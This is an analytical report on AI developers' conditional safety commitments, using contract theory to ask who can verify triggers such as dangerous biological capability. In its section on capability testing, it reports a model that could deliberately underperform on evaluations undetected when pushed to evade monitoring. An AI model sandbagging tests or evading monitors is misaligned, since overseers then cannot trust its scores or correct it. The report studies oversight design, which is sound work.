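# Conditional AI safety commitments whose triggers outsiders cannot verify

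## Conditional safety commitments and who can check them

A conditional safety commitment, or if-then commitment, is an AI developer's promise to take a stated precaution if a stated condition is met. In the standard example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place before releasing it. Other commitments call for delaying a model or halting its development. The leading developers have published such commitments since 2023, mostly as voluntary company policy. The company that makes a commitment is usually best placed to know whether its condition has been met.

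Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, worked through the weapons example in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The condition is met if the model could advise this person well enough that an attempt to make a catastrophic weapon would have a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The developer may then release the model only in a form that would reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor store the model.

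Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a working version of the same promise in its catastrophic-risk policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text as current on 2 December. Both versions have four parts: a trigger (the "if"), a determination (the formal decision on whether the trigger has occurred), a consequence (the "then") and an enforcer (someone who can penalize the developer for ignoring the other three).

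| Part | Karnofsky's example | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model gives a novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon | The model can "significantly help" people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Determination | Tests, from laboratory trials with a harmless stand-in down to written questions | Staff draft a risk assessment; the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
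| Consequence | Safeguards that withstand determined misuse, and weights secure against terrorists; otherwise no release and no storage | Protections at least as strong as the present ones: filters that block dangerous exchanges, vetting of users exempt from the filters, searches for ways around them, security controls |
| Enforcer | At first the developer itself; later, outside auditors and regulators | No outside party. The board and a governing trust receive the decision, staff can report breaches, and a third party reviews procedure about once a year |

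Karnofsky's trigger, unlike Anthropic's, includes numbers, but they are of limited help because they are hard to measure. Measuring a 10 percent chance of success directly would mean recruiting novices, equipping them and having them try to build the weapon, with a control group working without the model. Karnofsky describes that experiment but considers it impractical. Developers run easier tests instead, and somebody has to judge what the results mean. At Anthropic, the two executives who make that judgment also decide how it affects release and development, and words like "significantly" give them considerable discretion. The yearly outside review does not cover their judgment, because Anthropic limits it to whether the company followed its own procedures.

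### Where the form came from

The general design goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a proposal published on 26 September 2023 by METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR wanted developers to decide in advance which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections would contain them, how to catch early signs of them, and whether the company was prepared to pause if its protections fell behind. It also asked for accountability, which included enabling "key stakeholders" to verify that a developer was keeping its commitments, or at least notice if it was not.

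Anthropic's first policy had taken effect a week before, on 19 September. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the first as a public commitment not to train or release catastrophically dangerous models until safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the third version of its policy. The three companies differed in how much they fixed in advance. According to Karnofsky, OpenAI barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, and barred further development of any that scored above "high". Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards, but left the choice of safeguards for each level to be made case by case.

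At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to write similar frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme, to give up a model altogether if no safeguard could keep its risks below the threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, twelve companies published or updated such a document in 2025. These documents are usually called frontier safety frameworks, and each is a developer's published policy on catastrophic risk. They typically contain more than if-then commitments. Anthropic's, for instance, now includes a roadmap of safety goals that the company explicitly declines to call hard commitments.

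The promise was made conditional so that people could agree on what to do without agreeing on how near the danger is. METR hoped to win over both those who wanted a moratorium on AI development and those who thought it too early to worry. Both can sign the same text, because someone who expects dangerous models next year can expect the promise to produce safeguards next year, while a sceptic can expect it to require little more than some testing. Karnofsky made the same case, and he and METR also saw the policies as a trial run for regulation. Neither thought voluntary promises would be enough on their own.

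METR qualified this argument by saying that developers would stop in the dangerous cases and continue in the others "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" But people who disagree about the danger can accept this compromise only if they also trust whoever interprets the evidence. If the developer interprets it and nobody can check, the people who are worried have given up their demand for immediate caution and must rely on the developer's later judgment.

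### Observable and verifiable

Economists who study contracts distinguish between knowing that a condition has been met and being able to prove it. Suppose a landlord promises a tenant a month's rent back if the repair of a damp wall turns out to be shoddy. Both watch the builder plaster over the damp, so both know the work is bad. But the wall looks fine in photographs, the builder has moved away, and a judge who hears the landlord and tenant contradict each other cannot tell who is right. The quality of the repair is observable, because both parties know it, but not verifiable, because the tenant cannot prove it to a court or anyone else with the power to enforce the promise. A refund that was due if a damp meter read above a set figure on 1 March would be verifiable, although the meter might miss the fault.

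It is harder to hold anyone to this kind of promise with AI. The tenant can at least see the wall, but the people whom a dangerous model would put at risk never see the test results, so they often can't tell whether the trigger has been met.

The developer's own staff know the most, though their access varies. Anthropic commits to giving at least 200 employees the full text of its Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose, and the rest of its regular-clearance staff a lightly redacted version. Employees who think a determination is wrong can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement terms to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

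Some reviewers have inside access, on terms that vary widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. Two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had the private report and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside readers cannot repeat the review, so they can only weigh METR's word against Anthropic's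 on whether a trigger has been met. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Outsiders have since gained more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with "employee-like access". In an earlier essay, Amodei had called this the key step for making commitments to slow AI development verifiable. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the passage and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right in the economists' sense of "verifiable", because an embedded evaluator can observe the trigger, but the trigger becomes verifiable only when the evaluator's finding carries weight with someone who can enforce the promise.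 Still, Gyges's broader conclusion that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all looks too strong, since METR publicly contradicted the company in November.

A regulator could supply the missing power to demand evidence. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Publication lets officials read a commitment, but it does not by itself give them the evidence behind a developer's determination of whether a trigger has been met. The laws differ in how much more officials can demand. Amodei wants legislation to require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, which would give regulators access much closer to what reviewers now get by invitation.

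The public gets a redacted version of the Risk Report. Anthropic may redact material to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, and it discloses that each redaction exists. It acknowledges that a report may be so heavily redacted that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". It guarantees an outside review of such a report only if the report also covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Unless the governing trust asks for a review, Anthropic's duty to allow one therefore depends on a trigger that no outsider determines. In practice, Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum, as METR's reviews show.

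### When the developer does not know either

Often the developer itself is unsure whether a risk is high enough to trigger a commitment. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing quick tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. The company had supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". In this grey zone, a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high.

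Automated AI research is another case. The same month, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of changes to the policy that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had declared in a securities filing that it had met a revised version of the threshold, based on the progress it expected. A day before the filing, it had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

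When a company's staff know whether a trigger has occurred but a court does not, opening the files to someone trustworthy may settle the matter. This won't help if the staff don't know either, because the files won't contain the answer. It is hard for outsiders to tell which situation they are in, so a company that privately knew its trigger had occurred could claim to be uncertain, and few people could contradict it.

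Developers have behaved better than that worry might suggest when they could not tell whether a trigger had occurred. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. These companies acted as though the trigger had occurred. Anthropic did the same when it switched on stricter protections in May 2025. It says those protections came at a reasonable cost but later ones may not, which is partly why it rewrote its policy in February 2026. These cases are good evidence that developers will take precautions when the cost is reasonable, but much weaker evidence that they will take expensive ones.

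Nor does an expensive precaution prove that a developer was keeping a promise. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But Anthropic had said in April that it may pause whenever it sees fit, whether or not its policy requires it, and Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary. A company that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it chooses. An if-then commitment matters when the developer would rather continue and has to decide for itself whether the trigger has been met. Does the freedom to interpret the trigger make the commitment meaningless in that situation, and could a better trigger prevent this?

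## What contract theory says about conditions a court cannot check

Economists have studied promises like this since the 1980s, though usually those made by suppliers, prison companies and start-up founders rather than AI developers. They start from the observation that nearly every contract is incomplete, meaning that it does not settle, in enforceable terms, what is due in every situation that matters. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes real contracts as badly worded, ambiguous and missing important things.

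The usual explanation for incomplete contracts is that the parties cannot foresee everything, writing a term for each thing they can foresee is expensive, and some terms are hard to enforce because a court cannot establish the facts. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) summarizes the literature this way before criticizing it. AI policies have all of these problems. Developers writing in 2023 could not know which tests would still be informative three years later. A full definition of "significantly help" would run to many pages and still miss cases, and most of the evidence on whether a model meets it is inside the company. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied the same theory to the objectives that designers give AI systems, rather than to the promises that AI companies make.

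### Who decides when the terms run out

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) examines what happens in situations a contract doesn't cover. In its simplest example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies from a printer. New information then makes a second print run profitable, but the contract has no term about one, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to print. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control, the right to decide whatever the agreement leaves open, and they define ownership of an asset as holding such rights over it.

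Hart shows why it matters who has this right, using the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term coal contract but can't list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows it. The mine can now charge a great deal for switching to cleaner coal, because the plant has no good alternative nearby. A plant owner who sees this coming may build somewhere else, even at a higher transport cost. Buying the mine would solve this problem, since the plant's owner could then order clean coal. But the mine's manager would need the new owner's permission to try out ideas, and so would have less reason to look for them. Hart, who developed the model further with John Moore, concludes that the right should go wherever it does the least damage to such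 investments.

The same reasoning applies to an AI commitment even when its text looks complete. Suppose a policy says that the developer will delay any model that significantly helps people to make weapons. On paper, the developer has given up the right to release such a model. But if no outsider can establish that the model gives significant help, the developer still decides whether to delay. A court can do little more with a trigger that nobody can verify than with a missing term. The developer may still keep its word to protect its future dealings, and economists call an agreement sustained in this way a relational contract.

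Private prisons are a closer parallel than coal, because the people who suffer from a bad decision there did not sign the contract. Hart studied them with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. American prison contracts set detailed terms on food, hygiene, health care, work and education, but they are much less complete on the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards who may handle violence badly. Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent. A government that ran the prison itself could forbid such hiring, although its wardens would have less incentive to find improvements. The three economists therefore consider the case for private operation weak in maximum-security prisons and stronger in places like halfway houses, where violence is a smaller problem.

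The prison contracts also show that a long, detailed document can leave the most important decision open. Anthropic's policy is exact about how many employees must see its full Risk Reports, but not about how much help with weapons a model must give before the policy's safeguards are required.

### Control that changes hands on a signal

A contract can also specify when control passes from one party to another. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton analyzed this in 1992 for an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money. The entrepreneur wants profit but also enjoys running the company and pursuing a vision for it, benefits the investor cannot share. An entrepreneur with permanent control may keep a failing business going, and an investor who foresees this may refuse to invest. If the investor has permanent control instead, they may pursue profit even when the entrepreneur loses more than the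 investor gains. The entrepreneur would pay the investor to hold back but has no money. Under some assumptions, the best contract leaves the entrepreneur in charge in good times and puts the investor in charge in bad ones.

A court may be unable to tell good times from bad, so the contract relies on a signal that the court can verify and that usually matches the true state. Hart finds significant support for this idea in a study of venture capital contracts by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg. In those contracts, an investor may gain control of the votes or the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set figure. This can happen even if the company missed the figure because of one unlucky quarter.

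Contingent control is attractive for AI because nobody has to prove that the entrepreneur broke a promise or managed badly. A commitment could transfer the decision to release a model from the chief executive to an outside body once the model passes a certain public score. The score would be a proxy for the danger, with some errors in both directions. Anthropic's policy instead leaves the determination with its executives.

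The new decision-maker would also have to know enough to decide well. Grossman and Hart assume that a change of ownership does not in itself make anything new observable, since an outside partner can contract for any audit that an owner could order. They add in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right too. This exception fits AI developers well, because reviewers mostly see what a developer agrees to show them. An outside body that took over a release decision would therefore need a right to the test data, and probably some cooperation from the staff who understand it. Hart similarly notes that buying the mine would be worth little if its manager were irreplaceable, because the manager could then demand a huge raise for producing the right coal.

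### A game that makes honesty pay

Maskin and Tirole challenged the foundations of this theory. They argued that the court doesn't need to know the state if both parties know it. People who can't describe future events may still be able to estimate what they stand to gain or lose, so they can write a contract about those gains and losses and fill in the physical details later. To give them a reason to do so honestly, Maskin and Tirole drew on a type of game that John Moore and Rafael Repullo had published in 1988. One party reports the state, and the other may challenge the report. If challenged, the first party must make a further choice, and what it chooses will depend on the true state. The court only enforces the rules of the game, which concern reports, choices and payments that it can see.

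In this example, with invented figures, a developer has promised to add safeguards costing $10 million if its model crosses a danger threshold. The developer and a challenger, perhaps a testing organization with full access, both know whether the model is above the threshold. The game also uses a $40 million bond, which the developer forfeits if anyone publicly demonstrates the dangerous capability within a year. If the model is below the threshold, the chance of forfeiting the bond is 5 percent, allowing for mistakes, so the bond costs the developer $2 million on average. If the model is above the threshold, the chance is 60 percent and the average cost is $24 million.

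1. The developer reports "above threshold" or "below threshold". If it reports "above", it installs the safeguards and the game ends.
2. If it reports "below", the challenger can accept or challenge the report. If the challenger accepts, the developer releases the model without the safeguards.
3. If the challenger objects, the developer pays a $15 million fine to a third party. It must then either install the safeguards or post the bond.
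4. If the developer installs the safeguards, the challenger collects the $15 million. If the developer posts the bond, the challenger has to pay the third party $15 million as well.

| What happens | Developer's cost if the model is below the threshold | Developer's cost if the model is above it | Challenger's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports "above" | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Developer reports "below", no challenge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
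| Developer reports "below", challenge, safeguards | 15 + 10 = 25 | 15 + 10 = 25 | gains 15 |
| Developer reports "below", challenge, bond | 15 + 2 = 17 | 15 + 24 = 39 | loses 15 |

The game is easiest to solve backward from the developer's last choice. By then the developer has already paid the fine, so it only compares the cost of the safeguards with that of the bond. The safeguards cost 10 either way, but the bond costs 24 if the model is dangerous and 2 if it is harmless, so only a developer with a dangerous model chooses the safeguards. The challenger therefore gains 15 by challenging a lie and loses 15 by challenging the truth. A developer with a dangerous model can expect lying to cost it 25 and honesty to cost it 10, so it reports "above threshold" and installs the safeguards. Nobody pays a fine, and the court never has to learn anything about the model.

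The bond is needed because danger from AI falls mostly on other people. In the textbook version of the game, a buyer reports how much a good is worth to them, and the final choice is whether to take it at a special price. That choice reveals the good's value to the buyer because the buyer acts in their own interest. But a developer might make the same choices with a dangerous model as with a harmless one, in which case those choices couldn't reveal which it had. Maskin and Tirole's theorem has a corresponding limit, since it covers only contracts that leave the parties equally well off in any two situations where their own preferences are the same. A safety commitment has to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one even if neither the developer nor the challenger would suffer from the danger. A bond or legal liability can give the developer a financial stake in the danger, but only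 if somebody can eventually prove the capability or the harm. Some verification is therefore still needed even in this ideal version, although the proof can come later and be uncertain.

### Why the game breaks down

One objection is that the parties may not go through with the punishments. Once the challenger has disputed a report, both sides may be about to lose money to a third party, and they would do better to settle and share it. If they expect to settle, the fines no longer deter lying. Hart and Moore replied to Maskin and Tirole in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which contracts really are incomplete. Hart later explained that this defence assumes the parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use a third party, and can always renegotiate after playing the game, and he is not comfortable with those assumptions. Maskin and Tirole argue that rational parties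 could find a way to rule out renegotiation, and that their result survives renegotiation if the parties are even slightly averse to risk.

A more damaging objection for AI is that the parties may not be certain of the state. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) considers a game in which a buyer reports whether a good is worth 14 or 10. The buyer tells the truth when both sides are certain of the value. But when each side has only a private signal that is very likely to be right, and the buyer's signal is much more reliable than the seller's, truth-telling fails, however small the doubt.

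The same reasoning applies to the developer. Suppose the developer finds that its model is above the threshold but reports "below". The challenger's tests also indicate "above", but the challenger knows that the developer has better data. If it expects developers to be honest, it will conclude that its own tests were probably wrong. A challenge would then probably cost it $15 million, so it accepts the report. The developer can predict this, which gives it a strong incentive to lie. Aghion and colleagues found no equilibrium that approaches full honesty as the doubt shrinks, even when players can randomize. With a different pattern of signals, they found an equilibrium in which the buyer always reports the low value and the seller never objects. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, responds by considering a narrower class of doubts, on the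 grounds that each player typically knows its own preferences best. That is unlikely to fix this game, because the problem arises from the developer knowing more than the challenger.

Outside reviewers of AI companies are in much the same position as this challenger, except that they pay no fine for being wrong. That may help explain why METR was willing to contradict Anthropic in November with less information than the company had. Removing the fine makes it easier to speak up, but the fine also kept the challenger from disputing honest reports.

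Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's article, Hart knew of no contract that used a game like this, and he concluded that people are not as rational as the theory requires. In the laboratory experiments in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2016), buyers reported whether a good was worth 70 or 20. If the seller challenged the report, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and then received a new offer at a price that only a liar should accept. With full information, the later stages went almost perfectly. Sellers challenged more than 90 percent of lies and fewer than 5 percent of truthful reports. But buyers with a high-value good lied more than 30 percent of the time, largely because they feared being challenged even if they told the truth.

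When the experimenters made the signals only 90 or 95 percent accurate, lying rose by another 15 to 25 percentage points, and it did not fall as the players gained experience. Signals that were 99 percent accurate produced about as much lying as 95 percent accurate signals. Protecting buyers from any challenge after a "high" report cut lying sharply under full information, but lying remained common when signals were noisy. The developer's game above already has this protection, since nobody can challenge a report of "above threshold". The effect of noise is therefore the more relevant finding, since real tests for dangerous capabilities are surely less than 99 percent accurate.

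In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening identified a different problem, revenge. In their version of the game, a seller could make a good more valuable through costly effort, and both sides saw the result. The buyer then announced a value, the seller could challenge it, and a challenged buyer paid a large fine before receiving a counter-offer. For example, a buyer who claimed that a good worth 200 was worth only 100 might be offered it for 105. Accepting was the profitable choice, but buyers rejected about 80 percent of counter-offers. Buyers typically understated the value by a little, and sellers, expecting retaliation, seldom challenged them. When pairs could opt out of the game, most did. Lowering the fine did not help much. Only 34.5 percent of reports were truthful, and buyers still rejected 65 percent of counter-offers after small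 lies.

In the developer's game, a developer caught lying about a dangerous model loses an extra $14 million if it posts the bond out of spite instead of installing the safeguards. The challenger ends up $30 million worse off, because it pays a fine instead of collecting one. The developer would therefore retaliate if it was willing to spend 47 cents to cost the challenger a dollar. Doubling both fines, which is supposed to deter lies, lowers this threshold to 23 cents. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, derive a threshold of this kind and prove that every game in the standard family fails for some mix of vengeful and forgiving players.

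The final article, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening 2021), reaches a more hopeful conclusion than the working paper. It uses the results to redesign the game, and the new version achieved high rates of truth-telling. Under the new rules, the seller feels wronged by the same reports that the seller ought to challenge, so anger helps enforcement. The experiments therefore count against the standard game more than against the whole idea. They also involved individuals rather than companies, and executives who answer to shareholders may be less willing to pay for revenge. But a developer has an easy way to retaliate that the laboratory buyers lacked, because it can give an awkward reviewer less access next time.

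### Promises without a second party

Most contract theory is about two parties who negotiate, pay each other and can both go to court. An AI safety commitment usually has only one party, the developer, who writes the text and can usually amend it. The public is supposed to benefit, and nobody pays the developer for the promise.

Grossman and Hart's main point still applies despite these differences. They treat ownership as the purchase of residual rights, and the public has purchased none. In their account, an owner keeps every right it has not given away and the government has not taken, so a developer starts with full control over its models. A voluntary policy limits that control only to the extent that the developer can't undo it, which may be very little if the developer can reinterpret the trigger or rewrite the policy.

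Grossman and Hart's account of where the harm occurs needs more adjustment. They assume that once the parties know the situation, they bargain their way to an efficient decision. The power plant pays the mine for clean coal, and the harm is that people were afraid to make some investments beforehand. The public can't easily pay a developer to delay a model, because it has nobody to make the offer and no obvious way to collect the money, so the release decision itself can be inefficient. Aghion and Bolton's model fits better here because their entrepreneur also lacks the means to buy a better decision, so who makes the decision matters a great deal.

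A legislator who decides that a law can wait because the companies have made promises is still relying on the developer as the plant relies on the mine. The delay resembles the plant's investment, because the lost time is hard to recover if the developer later interprets its trigger narrowly.

The report-and-challenge game fits AI commitments least well. Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn the state. With AI the challenger rarely does, and in the grey zone the developer doesn't either, so there may be no certain knowledge for the game to reveal. The best-informed challengers are probably the developer's own employees, who could hardly afford a large fine and whose employer can retaliate in ways that no experiment would allow. A voluntary policy also lacks the game's fines and costly choice. It leaves only a developer's report that outsiders may dispute, which can come close to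 cheap talk, a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, that doesn't bind the speaker and that cannot be checked. The experiments are still useful for designing outside review, because they suggest that better data is not enough if reviewers fear the consequences of a correct challenge.

Contingent control is more promising because it requires neither an informed challenger nor proof of danger at the moment of decision. But it only works if the developer cannot reverse the transfer of control. A venture investor gets control of the board when earnings fall because the company agreed to this in a contract in return for money, and a court will enforce the contract. If a developer merely announced in its safety policy that an outside body would take over once a model scored above a certain level, it could withdraw the announcement before any model reached that level. The outside body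 would therefore need a legal right to take control, through a contract, the company's charter or a statute.

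## How developers decide whether a model has a dangerous capability

Even if a contract or statute transfers control when a trigger occurs, somebody has to decide whether the trigger has occurred. When the trigger is a dangerous capability, developers decide in steps. They begin with a threat model, a description of how someone could use the AI model to cause a catastrophe. They choose tests that stand in for the dangerous act, try to get the model to perform as well as it can, and compare its scores with a cut-off. Executives or a committee then decide what the scores mean. Outsiders can check some of these steps, but a developer that wants a particular answer can influence each of them to some extent.

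### From a feared attack to a decision

Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimal set of capabilities involved. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives the resulting threshold for weapons of mass destruction, which a model crosses if it substantially increases the ability of a "low-resourced actor" to cause mass casualties. Outsiders can read this definition but not the threat models behind it. The company withholds those to prevent misuse, which is a good reason, but outsiders then can't tell whether it had in mind a student working alone or a small team with some training. The same model could cross the threshold if the actor is the team but not if the actor is the student.

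The result also depends on the baseline. Google DeepMind compares the model's help with what the person could do without any generative AI. A developer that instead compared its model with rival models already on the market could nearly always find that it added little.

Developers mostly test for dangerous capabilities with written questions that stand in for the dangerous act. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a typical set for an assistant that browses the web and runs code, including 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments and 108 on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Outsiders can rerun a public test, but a model may have seen the answers in training or may look them up online. Private tests avoid some of this problem but are harder for outsiders to check. The developer also chooses what to test, and a threshold without a test is unlikely ever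 to trigger anything. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis of the same release, points out that OpenAI treats autonomy as the main capability that calls for safeguards against a misbehaving model, but does not seem to measure it.

A test only shows what a model did on that occasion, so testers try to bring out its best performance, a practice called elicitation. OpenAI tested versions of the model that it had trained not to refuse dangerous requests, and warned that even these scores were a lower bound. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the same assistant. Partway through its work, the assistant apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches. It then scored below an older model on some of the questions. SecureBio noticed and reported the change, but someone who saw only the scores could not have told whether the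 model lacked the capability or the test had failed to bring it out. A developer that wants a low score can therefore get one without falsifying anything, by ending its elicitation efforts early.

The model might also deliberately underperform on evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could do so undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This finding makes a low score somewhat weaker evidence of safety, though it doesn't show that the model underperforms unprompted.

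The scores then need a cut-off, and expert performance is an obvious candidate. It gave OpenAI no clear answer for ChatGPT Agent:

| Test | Human scores for comparison | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Average, 40% | Above the average, as was GPT-4o, a much older model |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80th percentile of PhD experts, 63%; expert consensus, 80% | Between the two |
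| Correcting laboratory protocols | Median expert, 42%; expert consensus, 54% | Below both |

The middle row suggests that the assistant knew more than most specialists, while the last row suggests that it was worse than a typical one. The threshold concerns how much harm a novice could do with the model's help, so someone has to judge what these comparisons with specialists imply about that. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* partly addresses this problem by adding an earlier "alert threshold", which flags that a model may have reached a dangerous level and needs closer study.

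OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the assistant. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skills, and that some of its mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. But they also thought the real threat was a resourceful novice who kept trying. A reader could fairly conclude from this either that the model had a dangerous capability or that it did not.

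At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind's release decisions go to an internal Responsibility and Safety Council. Outsiders can check that these bodies exist and read their decisions, but seldom learn who disagreed or how close the decision was.

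### Ruling out and ruling in

A developer can rule out a dangerous capability by showing that the model lacks something the dangerous act requires. Google DeepMind does this with multiple-choice questions about knowledge it describes as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm, so a model that gets them wrong is less likely to be dangerous. To conclude that a model has the capability, the developer needs evidence that the model's help would be enough in practice.

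Failing a quick biology test is good evidence that a model isn't dangerous, but passing one doesn't show that it is. A driving theory test has the same limit, since a learner who fails isn't ready to drive, but one who passes may still be unable to park. Once Anthropic's models passed the quick biology tests, the company could not tell from those results whether the models were dangerous. A model is in this grey zone if it passes the tests that a harmless model could pass but has not passed one that only a dangerous model could.

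Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so it mostly undermines a conclusion that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Leaked test answers make a model look more capable than it is, so they mostly undermine a conclusion that it has one. Before relying on either conclusion, an outsider would want to know how hard the developer tried to avoid the error that favors it.

When a model is in the grey zone, its safeguards depend on the policy's default. The model gets stronger safeguards if the policy requires them unless the developer has ruled the capability out, but not if the policy requires them only once the developer has ruled it in, even though the model's scores are the same. This default can matter more than the exact wording of the threshold.

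### Biology

Anthropic's 2025 policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that had reached the threshold for help with weapons or that Anthropic had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore had to rule out that a model was near the threshold before it could go without these protections, but it gave no figure for how far below was sufficient. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier that year, had not needed the protections, but that the company began preparing them because it thought later models might. It released Claude Opus 4 with the protections in place in May 2025.

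OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar decisions that summer, and all three companies worded them carefully.

| Model | What the developer had concluded | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | The model did not need protections beyond ASL-3 | Whether it needed ASL-3 |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | It was slightly more capable than models already "on the cusp" of the threshold | Whether it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm; OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" |
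| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind, August 2025) | It knew enough, in some scenarios, to reach the alert threshold | Whether it had reached the critical level; "further study is required" |

None of the three developers declared that its model had crossed the threshold, but all three added safeguards. OpenAI repeated its statement that it lacked definitive evidence almost word for word for GPT-5. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee saying that releasing ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

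Each of OpenAI's recent models was only a little better at biology than the last, but the company argued that enough small improvements would eventually cross the threshold. Under this reasoning, a developer can't avoid a trigger by comparing each new model only with its predecessor and reporting "no significant change" indefinitely.

It is less clear whether these companies were keeping a promise or doing more than they had promised. Anthropic's announcement supports both readings. It says that the company's policy required the stricter protections for any model it had not shown to be far enough below the threshold, which seems to describe Claude Opus 4. But it also says that the policy "allows" the company to err on the side of caution, and that the company had acted proactively. Anthropic kept the option of removing or adjusting the protections if it later concluded that the model was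 below the threshold. The difference had no practical effect in May 2025, because Anthropic applied the protections either way, but it would matter if a developer wanted to stop taking the precaution.

By February 2026, Anthropic had found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing one would help persuade other companies and governments to act, as well as activate its own safeguards. Anthropic could protect its own model without settling whether the model was dangerous. But it acknowledged that the uncertainty weakened its case to others, so it could not ask a competitor to take on similar burdens on the same evidence.

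### What a laboratory trial could settle

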